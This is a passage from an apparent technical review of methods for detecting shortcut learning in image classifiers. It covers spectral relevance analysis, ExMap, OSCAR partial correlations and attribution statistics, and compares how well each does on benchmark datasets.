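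Some natural shortcuts are not visible. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't name the features that reveal it. If a disease is more common in one sex in the training data, those features become a shortcut that nobody can outline. The closest planted equivalent is the blurred background, which the attribution methods handled worst even when the researchers knew it was there. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* does report regions linked to sex in brain scans and chest radiographs, but finding them required sex labels for the patients.

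## Searching whole datasets for recurring attribution patterns

Sorting a model's attribution maps into groups can reveal a shortcut that an average over the whole dataset would hide. If a model recognises most horses by shape and the rest by a watermark, its attribution maps for horses should fall into two groups, and a clustering algorithm can find them without any information about watermarks. Someone still has to decide whether a group reflects a shortcut, and the methods differ mainly in who makes that decision and when.

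### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), on which most later methods build. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They ran it on one class at a time, in five steps:

1. Compute a map for every image of the class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
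2. Shrink each map to 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance inside each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a graph by linking each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Compute the graph's eigenvalues, which show how many groups the maps form.
5. Look at the maps and images in each group.

The fourth step needs some explanation. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The graph Laplacian is $L=D-W$. For any list of numbers $v$, one per map,

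$$v^{\top}Lv=\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

This is zero only if linked maps have the same number. If the graph has $c$ unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number, so $L$ has exactly $c$ eigenvalues equal to zero. A few stray links between the pieces raise all but one of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. The next eigenvalue is still much larger, and the number of eigenvalues before this jump, called the eigengap, is the number of groups.

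Suppose three maps peak on a tag, three peak on a horse, and each map is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Adding one link between a tag map and a horse map changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56, with still a clear gap after the second. If all six maps are linked to one another, the eigenvalues are 0 and five 6s, which indicates a single group.

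Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.

### The horse watermark and the padded aeroplanes

They applied the method to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One of their two models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a summary of local edge patterns to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet. The two had similar average precision on horses, at 80.5% and 81.6%.

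For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues indicated four groups of relevance maps for horse images. Relevance fell on the horse and rider in one group and on the hurdles of show-jumping courses in another. The other two contained portrait and landscape photographs with a copyright watermark near the bottom edge. About a fifth of the horse images had such a watermark, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. Removing the watermark from an image made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier label the picture "horse".

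Attribution maps can follow whatever stands out in an image, as Clark and colleagues found with their own watermarks. Here, though, there is good evidence that the cluster of watermark maps shows more than the presence of watermarks in some images. The neural network's maps of the same photographs formed one group, and so did the photographs themselves. The edited images then confirmed that only the Fisher vector classifier depended on the watermark.

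However, the researchers had already found the watermark by inspecting individual heatmaps, so this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut.

The aeroplane images are better evidence that SpRAy can discover unknown cues. To make photographs square for the neural network, the team had copied the border pixels outwards, which usually gave aeroplane images plain blue strips. SpRAy found a small cluster of heatmaps with relevance on those strips, a pattern the team had missed when checking heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. Every other method they then tried for making the images square lowered the network's aeroplane score, and filling the strips with random noise lowered it most. But most of the network's relevance for aeroplanes fell on the aeroplane, so the strips were not its main cue. A cluster can therefore reveal a cue that a model uses without showing that the cue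 does much harm.

The second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, comes close to a label-free warning. It is low when a class's attribution maps split into well-separated groups, so it can be used to rank classes by how urgently they need inspection. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse class had the lowest $\lambda_2$ of all 20 classes, boats had the next lowest, and the rest were noticeably higher. The mathematics gives the reason for flagging low values, and the team took the settings from a standard clustering tutorial, so neither choice required labelled failures. But they had no fixed threshold and already knew that horses and boats were problem classes.

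A low $\lambda_2$ also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate variety. Lapuschkin and colleagues show a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or bow. These are all sound evidence, but they could form separate clusters. In SpRAy, a person inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect shortcuts, and the answer isn't always obvious. Most people would reject the watermark, but a show-jumping hurdle is harder to judge because its presence does make a horse more likely.

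### Why a shortcut in every example forms no cluster

Suppose every horse photograph had the watermark and the classifier always used it. All the maps would peak near the same place and link to one another, as in the example with a single group, and the eigengap would come after the first eigenvalue. A classifier that always used the horse could produce the same eigenvalues.

Clustering the maps of all classes together doesn't solve this. The watermark maps would form a separate group, but that group would coincide with the horse class. A model that recognised horses by their shape would also have distinctive maps for horses.

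The boat class was close to this situation. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water below them in almost every image, and counted parts of the boats as evidence against the class. SpRAy found only one or two weakly connected subgroups besides the main one. These were enough to rank boats second, perhaps because the water varies from picture to picture, but the water cue was not confined to a separate cluster.

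Simpler summaries worked better for the boats. The Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap showed relevance concentrated along the bottom of the image, whereas the neural network's peaked near the centre. The team also divided the mean positive relevance outside the annotators' boxes around the objects by the mean inside them, and this ratio was high for the Fisher vector classifier on boats. Such a ratio has the same limits as the object masks discussed earlier.

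When a shortcut is very common but not universal, the smallest cluster may contain the exceptions. An auditor who suspects that cluster will then draw the wrong conclusion.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under much harder conditions. They reimplemented five methods for correcting a model that uses a shortcut, and checked whether SpRAy could supply the group labels that four of them need. A group label records an image's class and whether the image contains the shortcut. The study did not repeat the PASCAL experiment.

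They used five sources of images: synthetic squares, celebrity faces sorted by smile, celebrity faces sorted by hair colour, tissue slides from two hospitals, and microscope images of ovarian follicles. All but the follicles came in two versions, for nine datasets in all. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the class in 98% of each class's images. In the asymmetric version, 98% of one class lacked the shortcut, while half of the other class had it. Each of these eight datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation images, so a minority group, in which the shortcut points to the wrong class, had eight training images and two validation images.

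The table shows how well SpRAy labelled the minority groups. Each percentage is the share of images that SpRAy placed in a minority group and that belonged there.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 100% and 82% | 100% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% | No usable labels |
| Blond hair | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
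| Tissue slides | Colour cast of the hospital | 73% in one class, no usable labels in the other | 82% |
| Follicles (one version) | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% | – |

Only the squares gave consistently good labels. The watermark result is the most surprising, given the earlier result for horse images in PASCAL. But Delzer and Bender put a watermark on every face and varied only its opacity, so the maps differed by degree. In PASCAL, the watermark was either present or absent, and it appeared in a fifth of the horse images, compared with 2% for each minority group in Delzer and Bender's data.

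Even these results took a lot of manual work. Four standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, although one of them, DBSCAN, occasionally did. Delzer and Bender therefore plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. Of the two plotting methods they used, UMAP separated the groups more sharply but also tended to split the majority group into pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect.

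The choice of network layer for the attributions had the largest effect. On the squares dataset, a middle layer separated bright from dark backgrounds much better than the penultimate layer, but on the other datasets one of the last two layers usually worked best. Attribution maps that looked clear to a person did not reliably give good clusters, and on the squares dataset some poor-looking maps gave very good ones.

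Delzer and Bender knew what each shortcut was and could check their clusters against the true labels while they searched for good settings. Because the search was fitted to labelled shortcuts, the percentages in the table are probably better than an auditor could expect with an unknown shortcut. Delzer and Bender themselves doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the clusters.

However, in some of the failures, SpRAy may have found real shortcuts that nobody planted. On the tissue slides, it grouped images from one hospital that had a black bar across them, which by chance appeared in only one class. On the hair-colour data, it often grouped faces by background colour. The study counts these results as errors because it measures agreement with the intended shortcut and has no labels for checking others.

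The results for correcting models were more encouraging. With true group labels, explanation-based methods had the best average group accuracy on eight of the nine datasets. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which edits images until the model changes its answer, then has a teacher judge whether the class has really changed. It came first on six datasets and raised average group accuracy on the symmetric squares from 51.1% to 94.5%. It needs no group labels, but it relies on the teacher's judgement. In the experiments, the teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, and an auditor may not have such a trusted reference.

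Replacing the true group labels with SpRAy's labels sometimes undid the correction. One method, RR-ClArC, penalises a network for responding to the direction in its internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut. On the follicles, it raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. Part of this difference is noise, because on the symmetric squares the same method did better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%), although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. With only two validation images in each minority group, choosing the best version of a model depended heavily on luck.

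### Retraining on clusters without naming them

*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) computes a trained model's relevance maps for the validation images and clusters the maps from all classes together. It then combines each image's cluster with its class label to form pseudo-groups, so two classes and two clusters give four pseudo-groups. A standard correction method uses these as if they were true group labels, so there is no need to identify which cluster is the shortcut.

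Their main correction method is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer, using data with equal numbers from each group. They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever true group the model handles worst. Their tests included Waterbirds, where the model must tell water birds from land birds and the background is the shortcut, and CelebA, where it must classify hair colour and gender is the shortcut.

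The competing methods differ in how much they rely on group labels. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss and needs group labels throughout. Just Train Twice gives more weight to the examples a first model got wrong, and uses group labels only for validation. MaskTune uses no group labels and hides the features a model relied on most. GEORGE is the most similar method because it also clusters images into pseudo-groups, but it uses the network's internal features instead of attribution maps.

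| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| GEORGE with Group DRO | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| GEORGE with DFR | None | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| ExMap with DFR | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |

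ExMap did better than the other methods that don't use group labels, and on Waterbirds it slightly beat those that do. But it led GEORGE with DFR by only about one percentage point on both Waterbirds and CelebA, and by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three other datasets (coloured digits and two versions of a set of car pictures). Switching GEORGE from Group DRO to DFR made a much larger difference, 15.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.6 on CelebA. Most of ExMap's success therefore seems to come from the retraining method, not the attribution maps.

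The maps may help more when there are several shortcuts. In the full set of car pictures, both the background and a second object in the scene were shortcuts for the type of car. When both pointed to the wrong type, accuracy fell by 69.0 points with ordinary training, 63.4 with GEORGE and DFR, 30.7 with ExMap, and 14.2 with DFR using true labels for both shortcuts.

Chakraborty and colleagues also report that the choice of clustering algorithm hardly mattered, which seems to contradict Delzer and Bender. But Chakraborty's team judged the clusters by accuracy after retraining, which can improve even if many images are in the wrong group. Delzer and Bender point out that earlier tests of correction methods often had many minority images for validation, while their own test had two per group.

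ExMap balances the clusters without anyone having to decide whether they reflect a shortcut. Balancing reduces the model's reliance on a shortcut if there is one, and probably does little harm if the clusters reflect two legitimate ways of recognising a bird. However, ExMap doesn't flag shortcut learning, because it would retrain a sound model in the same way. Only tests with true group labels showed that the retraining had helped.

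The method also can't correct a shortcut that appears in every example of one class and nowhere else. The pseudo-group of that class without the shortcut would be empty, leaving no examples to balance the data with.

### Comparing ranked regions across three models

An auditor who already suspects a particular attribute can test for it directly. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) does this with OSCAR, the three-model comparison mentioned earlier. The three models are the model under test, a reference model trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the attribute.

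For each model, OSCAR ranks the blocks of every attribution map by their average attribution. The model's rank profile consists of each block's median rank over all test images. Ranking removes differences in scale between the models, and averaging within blocks reduces pixel-level noise.

The profiles of the tested model and the attribute model could be similar for innocent reasons, such as a face always being in the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore removes what the reference model's profile explains from both, and correlates what is left. If $\rho_{TA}$, $\rho_{TR}$ and $\rho_{AR}$ are the ordinary correlations between the tested (T), attribute (A) and reference (R) profiles, this partial correlation is

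$$\rho_{TA\cdot R}=\frac{\rho_{TA}-\rho_{TR}\,\rho_{AR}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TR}^2)(1-\rho_{AR}^2)}}$$

Suppose $\rho_{TA}$ is 0.6. If both profiles correlate at 0.7 with the reference, the partial correlation is only 0.22, because the reference accounts for most of the similarity. If both correlate with it at only 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.58.

Achara and colleagues tested hair colour in CelebA with gender as the shortcut, and both fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans with sex as the shortcut. For the faces and radiographs, they trained the models they tested on 10,000 images, of which only 50 went against the link between the shortcut and the class. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 for those two tasks, and 0.89 for the brain scans.

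To test whether the measure could also indicate that a model had no shortcut, they gradually added more images that contradicted the link. The partial correlation fell towards zero for the radiographs and became negative for the faces, while worst-group accuracy rose. This is stronger evidence than the high values alone, because it shows that the measure changes with the strength of the shortcut.

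It also did better than checking whether a network contains information about the attribute. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of the biased face network with an AUROC of 0.982 and from those of the balanced network with an AUROC of 0.972, although the balanced network relied on gender much less.

OSCAR assesses significance with a permutation test, which shuffles the block labels 10,000 times and counts how often chance gives a correlation as strong as the real one. This test is probably too lenient, because it treats the blocks as independent when neighbouring blocks have similar attributions, and this makes the p-values too small. The similarity is especially strong in the Grad-CAM maps that Achara and colleagues used. The last layer of ResNet-50, one of their networks, has a 7 × 7 grid for images of this size, so a map has at most 49 independent values,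 but they divided it into more than 49 blocks. They also resampled the test images to get confidence intervals, but these measure the uncertainty from the choice of images and don't correct the p-values.

OSCAR can also show which blocks contribute most to the partial correlation. In the biased face network, reducing the influence of those blocks and strengthening the blocks linked to the task raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. Using shuffled versions of the same map left it at about 21%. On radiographs, one network improved only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and the other got slightly worse. The team used labelled groups to choose the strength of the adjustment, but the comparison with shuffled maps suggests that the blocks mattered in the face network.

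The method requires someone to label the attribute for enough images to train two extra models. The images must also be roughly aligned so that a given block shows the same thing in each. The auditor decides what counts as a shortcut before the analysis starts, by naming the attribute.

OSCAR compares models instead of images, so it can detect a shortcut that affects every image of a class in the same way, which SpRAy can't. It still requires some images in which the shortcut and the class don't coincide. If every positive radiograph had a tag and no negative one did, the tag label would be identical to the diagnosis, and nobody could assemble a balanced training set for the reference model.

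### Several shortcut groups in one dataset

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* combines OSCAR's comparison with SpRAy's clustering, so that OSCAR's median does not hide a shortcut that appears in only some images. It calculates the partial correlation for each image separately and breaks it down into a map of the blocks that support it. It makes a second map for the task by comparing the tested model with the reference model after removing what the attribute model explains.

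The method then joins the two maps for each image and clusters the joined maps. It uses either k-means, which puts each image in a single group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which can describe an image as a mixture of patterns. The paper applies the method to five datasets, including faces, birds, radiographs and skin images, and reports several patterns within a dataset, with different error rates.

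In these maps, a block's contribution is the product of two standardised residuals, so it is positive when both models rank the block higher than expected and also when both rank it lower. For example, residuals of −1.5 and −1.2 give the same contribution, 1.8, as residuals of 1.5 and 1.2. A highlighted block may therefore be one that both models rank lower than expected. The paper acknowledges this and analyses the two cases separately.

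Clusters from this method are easier to interpret than SpRAy's because each comes with a measure of its link to a named attribute. An auditor can also inspect the clusters with high error rates first, although calculating those rates requires labelled test images. But the method needs the same three models and attribute labels as OSCAR, so someone must choose a suspect attribute before the clustering can show which images the shortcut affects and where in them it operates.

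## Comparing attribution statistics across trained models

Someone choosing between trained networks usually doesn't know which ones rely on a shortcut. An average statistic, such as mean attribution entropy over a set of images, would help if it were consistently higher or lower for networks that generalise badly. The closest tests of this compare networks trained with different methods and record their attribution maps and accuracy.

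### Learning rate, entropy and background attribution

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a network's weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues varied this rate and found that larger values reduce reliance on shortcuts. Their first experiments used planted shortcuts that agreed with the label in 90% or 97.5% of the training images but were unrelated to it in the test images. They trained every network to 100% training accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across learning rates for two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50.

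| Images | Shortcut | Network | Learning rates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% to 91.5% |
| Coloured digits | Colour | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7% to 86.4% |
| Two digits side by side | The brighter digit | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4% to 95.6% |
| Two digits side by side | The brighter digit | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% to 95.7% |
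| A photograph joined to a digit | The digit | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% to 47.5% |
| Corrupted photographs | Type of corruption | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% to 47.8% |

The proposed explanation is that networks learn the easy shortcut first, and a large learning rate makes them very confident while they still depend on it. The few images that contradict the shortcut then dominate the training loss. If the network favours one of two classes by a margin $m$, its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ when it is right and $\ln(1+e^{m})$ when it is wrong. If 10 of 100 images contradict the shortcut, those 10 account for 65% of the total loss at a margin of 2. At a margin of 6 they account for 99.6%, so the weight updates come almost entirely from images that the shortcut gets wrong.

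Barsbey and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens in ordinary datasets without planted shortcuts. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32 × 32 pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They then computed Integrated Gradients maps and used them to measure attribution entropy and the percentage of attribution that fell on the background, as marked by a separate segmentation network. On both datasets, models trained with larger learning rates had higher test accuracy, lower entropy and less attribution to the background.

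The size of these changes is unknown because Barsbey and colleagues plot both statistics on rescaled axes without values. The supplement lists value ranges only for the datasets with known shortcuts, and it omits both attribution statistics. Accuracy can be read from the plots, and lies between about 60% and 75% on CIFAR-10 and between 30% and 45% on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, where accuracy varied only between about 62.5% and 64%, the paper includes example maps but no results for entropy or background share.

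In the example maps for CIFAR, the low-rate networks attend to backgrounds and textures, and the high-rate ones to the outlines of objects. The team chose images that more than 75% of the high-rate networks but fewer than 25% of the low-rate ones classified correctly, so the maps mostly compare right answers with wrong ones and can't show how the networks differ when both are right.

### Why the learning-rate result is hard to interpret

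The learning rate affected both entropy and accuracy, which alone can produce a correlation between them. Suppose the logarithm of the learning rate correlates at −0.8 with entropy and at 0.9 with accuracy. Under the partial-correlation formula that OSCAR uses, entropy and accuracy would correlate at −0.72 even if they had no linear relationship after controlling for the learning rate. In that case, comparing the entropy of two networks trained at the same rate would not show which is more accurate.

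A better test would compare networks that share a learning rate and differ only in their random start. Barsbey and colleagues trained ten networks at a low rate and ten at a high rate for the example maps, but they don't report whether the more accurate networks in each group had lower entropy.

The learning rate could also plausibly lower entropy without changing which cues a network uses. Larger rates produced sparser activations, and a network with few active units might have more concentrated gradients. The team found that accuracy starts to improve at learning rates too small to affect activation sparsity. It would be worth checking whether entropy also falls in that range, since sparsity would then be an unlikely explanation.

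*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that small batches, like large learning rates, reduce reliance on shortcuts, because both strengthen a side effect of training on random samples of the data. If these settings vary across a collection of networks, a statistic that detects only the settings could appear to detect shortcuts. Anyone with the training logs can look up the settings without the statistic.

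The CIFAR datasets also have no ground truth for shortcut use. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that measuring shortcuts in natural datasets is an open problem, and they offer the two statistics as a way to approach it. Because they use the statistics to show that shortcuts exist in CIFAR, the same results can't also show that the statistics detect shortcuts. The background share is the more direct measure of the two, but its meaning depends on the class. For CIFAR-100 classes such as "sea" and "forest", what a segmentation network marks as background may be what the model is supposed to recognise.

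The team could have tested entropy properly on the planted datasets, where they knew which networks relied on the shortcut. They ran a similar test of attribution maps on the pairs of digits. For five types of network, the share of Integrated Gradients attribution on the correct digit followed the same pattern across learning rates as their main measure of core-feature use. This is good evidence that attribution maps can track shortcut reliance when someone knows where the shortcut is. Entropy would probably have failed the same test, since the two digits are about the same size.

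On the photographs joined to digits, entropy may even change in the opposite direction to the one expected. Suppose the digit's strokes cover 150 pixels and the photographed object covers 400. A network that spreads its attribution evenly over the digit has an entropy of 5.0, and one that spreads it evenly over the object has an entropy of 6.0. Entropy would then rise as the network shifted from the digit, which is the shortcut, to the object.

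Finally, the CIFAR networks differed by several percentage points in accuracy on an ordinary test set, so that test set already shows which is better. A warning from attribution statistics is most valuable when test accuracy looks fine.

### Adversarial training and concentrated maps

Adversarial training also makes maps more concentrated, but it lowers accuracy. Chalasani and colleagues compared it with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps compared with ordinary training, and by how many percentage points it lowered ordinary test accuracy. The first three datasets contain images. The last two contain tabular data on mushrooms and emails, for which the team trained logistic regression models instead of deep networks.

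| Dataset | Adversarial training: rise in Gini | Accuracy lost | L1 regularisation: rise in Gini | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

More concentrated maps went with higher accuracy in the learning-rate experiments, but here they went with lower accuracy on every dataset, including CIFAR-10, which both teams used. So we can't tell whether a network is better or worse from the concentration of its average map alone, even on familiar data.

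The L1 results are another reason for caution. On the two tabular datasets, an L1 penalty on the weights raised the Gini index almost as much as adversarial training did. In such simple models, Integrated Gradients scores are proportional to the weights times the inputs, so setting small weights to zero directly concentrates the attribution map, whichever features those weights belonged to.

Chalasani and colleagues wanted concise explanations, and their experiments didn't include a shortcut or a distribution shift. Their results can be relevant to shortcuts only if we assume that adversarially robust networks use better features, but robustness and feature quality are different properties. A network is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to the input don't change its answer, and such a network can still rely on a shortcut.

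As mentioned earlier, adversarial training mainly shrinks the weights of weak features, so a strong shortcut can survive it. The theorem makes this precise. Shift each feature $x$ by a constant so that its average is $a$ for one class ($y=1$) and $-a$ for the other ($y=-1$). The number $a$ then measures how strongly the feature goes with the label. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change that the adversary may make to a feature. For a single-layer model, and a feature that is independent of the others once the label is known, the average training update to a positive weight satisfies

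$$\overline{\Delta}\;\le\;\overline{g'}\,(a-\varepsilon)$$

where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss and is never negative. Suppose a faint lesion has $a=0.2$, a bright hospital tag has $a=0.9$, and $\varepsilon=0.3$. The bound is $-0.1\,\overline{g'}$ for the lesion, so its weight shrinks on average. For the tag the bound is $0.6\,\overline{g'}$, which leaves its weight free to grow.

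Adversarial training may still remove some shortcuts. For example, a scanner could leave a faint texture that predicts the hospital but is easy for an adversary to disturb. By the same inequality, training would then push the texture's weight towards zero. Whether adversarial training helps therefore depends on how visible the shortcut is.

### Standard and robust CLIP models

Bok and colleagues provide more recent data for comparing concentration with performance across five models: ordinary CLIP and four adversarially trained variants with the same architecture. Two variants were trained with TeCoA, which uses text labels during adversarial training, and two with FARE, which instead keeps the network's representations close to those of the original CLIP. The number in each variant's name gives the strength of the perturbations.

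For each model, the team predicted a representation from a person's brain scan and tested how often it identified the image the person had seen. In the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), people viewed everyday scenes. In the Generic Object Decoding dataset (GOD), the test categories did not occur in training. To make the attribution maps, the team hid patches of each NSD image and measured how much worse the image then matched the brain-based prediction.

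The Gini values below are averages over four people, and the retrieval rates are the team's averages over eight people for NSD and five for GOD.

| Model | Gini index on NSD | Right image picked first, NSD | Right image picked first, GOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.234 | 20% | 29% |
| TeCoA-2 | 0.236 | 27% | 42% |
| TeCoA-4 | 0.247 | 30% | 52% |
| FARE-2 | 0.252 | 30% | 34% |
| FARE-4 | 0.266 | 33% | 37% |

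On NSD, models with more concentrated attribution maps, as measured by the Gini index, have higher retrieval rates, with only one tie. This agreement mostly disappears on GOD, where both FARE models have a higher Gini index than both TeCoA models but lower retrieval rates. Kendall's τ between the Gini and retrieval rankings on GOD is only 0.2. On both datasets, ordinary CLIP ranks last on both measures, and within each training method the variant trained with stronger perturbations has the higher Gini index and retrieval rate.

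These patterns are weak evidence that attribution statistics can warn of shortcut learning. TeCoA-2's Gini index was on average only 0.002 higher than CLIP's, and it was lower for one of the four people. Within these models, the index for single images ranged from about 0.03 to 0.69. Four of the five models are also fine-tuned copies of the fifth, CLIP, so the comparison covers only two training methods at two strengths. Identifying an image from a brain scan is also a different task from classifying images when a shortcut stops working.

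The team also compared where the attribution fell. The rank correlation between CLIP's maps and the robust variants' maps averaged between 0.25 and 0.43, and the top 20% of pixels overlapped by 0.23 to 0.31, compared with 0.11 expected for unrelated maps. The models evidently weighted the images differently, although their entropies were nearly identical. But the team did not compare two ordinary CLIP models from separate training runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from robustness. Bok and colleagues looked for statistical evidence that the ordinary CLIP decoder gives more weight to the background and found nothing clear.

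### Networks trained to keep attribution inside expert masks

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) came to doubt that training a network to use the right features improves its attribution maps and its accuracy together, which they had set out to confirm. The two should improve together if attribution maps show whether a network uses the right features.

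They built three tasks in which a shortcut in the training data pointed the wrong way in the test data:

- In a synthetic task, networks had to tell images with one cross from images with two. A small box sat in one bottom corner for the first class and in the other for the second, and the corners were swapped in the test images.
- In the site task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one of two radiograph collections, and in testing 90% came from the other.
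- In the view task, networks had to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had entered through the patient's front or back, again with a 90% link that was reversed for testing.

Each image had a mask of the relevant area. The masks covered the crosses in the synthetic task and the radiologists' boxes around the pneumonia in the view task. In the site task, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the radiograph.

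The team compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with five methods that used these masks. Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the masked and full images. An adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two responses apart and trains the ResNet-18 to prevent this. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) both penalise gradients outside the mask. The team trained ten networks with each method, using different random starts, then measured the overlap between the mask and the top-scoring pixels, taking as many pixels as the mask contained.

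| Training method | Site task: AUROC | Site task: overlap with mask | View task: AUROC | View task: overlap with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

(The overlaps are for Integrated Gradients. The team also used plain gradients and occlusion.)

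ActDiff on the view task is the clearest counterexample. It raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, the best result of any method, while the overlap between its attribution maps and the radiologists' boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had some of the best maps on the same task, but its predictions were no better than guessing.

In the synthetic task, networks with higher overlap generalised better, but Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship across the networks in the two radiograph tasks. Using the averages in the table, the correlation between overlap and AUROC is about 0.5 for the site task and −0.1 for the view task. With six methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link on the site task remains possible.

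Another of their comparisons is more favourable to attribution maps. The team trained networks on versions of the data where the disease had no link to site or view. In ordinarily trained networks, removing the shortcut raised the overlap from 0.33 to 0.42 on the site task and from 0.05 to 0.10 on the view task, while AUROC rose to 0.93 and 0.76. The overlap varied by only 0.02 to 0.03 between random starts, so the difference was probably not due to chance. The test sets for the two versions of the data had different mixes of patients, which may explain part of the difference. Average overlap may still help to distinguish ordinarily trained networks with a shortcut from those without one, even though it couldn't rank networks that had undergone different corrections.

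The overlap is likely to be a poor guide. A network trained only on masked images can still respond to the background at test time, because the filters it learned inside the mask also react to similar patterns elsewhere. In the synthetic task, the masked networks generalised well even though their maps highlighted the box, which they could not have learned as a cue. Attribution to a shortcut therefore doesn't prove that the shortcut causes errors.

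A shortcut can also lie inside the mask. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues could have recognised a hospital from most regions of the image, and the site task used radiographs from one of the same sources. A circle that removes the edges leaves much of this information in the image. It also makes the overlap harder to interpret, because the size of the circle isn't given. Even a random map will have an overlap of 0.33 with a mask that covers half the image.

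Viviano and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point for each method using labelled validation images in which the shortcut was reversed, as in the test set, so the AUROC values are better than someone without such images could expect. Measuring overlap requires expert masks but no failure labels, and it is clear beforehand whether a high or low value should be better. Overlap also contains more information than entropy or the Gini index, which ignore location. If overlap can't rank these networks, there is little reason to expect concentration alone to do better, although the team didn't test it.

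### The geometry of internal representations

Other researchers look for warnings in a network's internal activations instead of its attribution maps. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, study the last layer before the output, where each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The images of one class form a cloud of points. If the clouds are easy to separate, they stay separable even after a random projection into a space with few dimensions. The number of dimensions needed to keep them separable at least half the time is

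$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

where $P$ is the number of classes, $D$ is the effective dimension of the clouds and $R$ is their effective radius. The remaining quantity, $\Psi$, is a number between 0 and 1 that the team calls utility, and higher values make the classes easier to separate. All three measures give more weight to the points that matter most for telling the classes apart.

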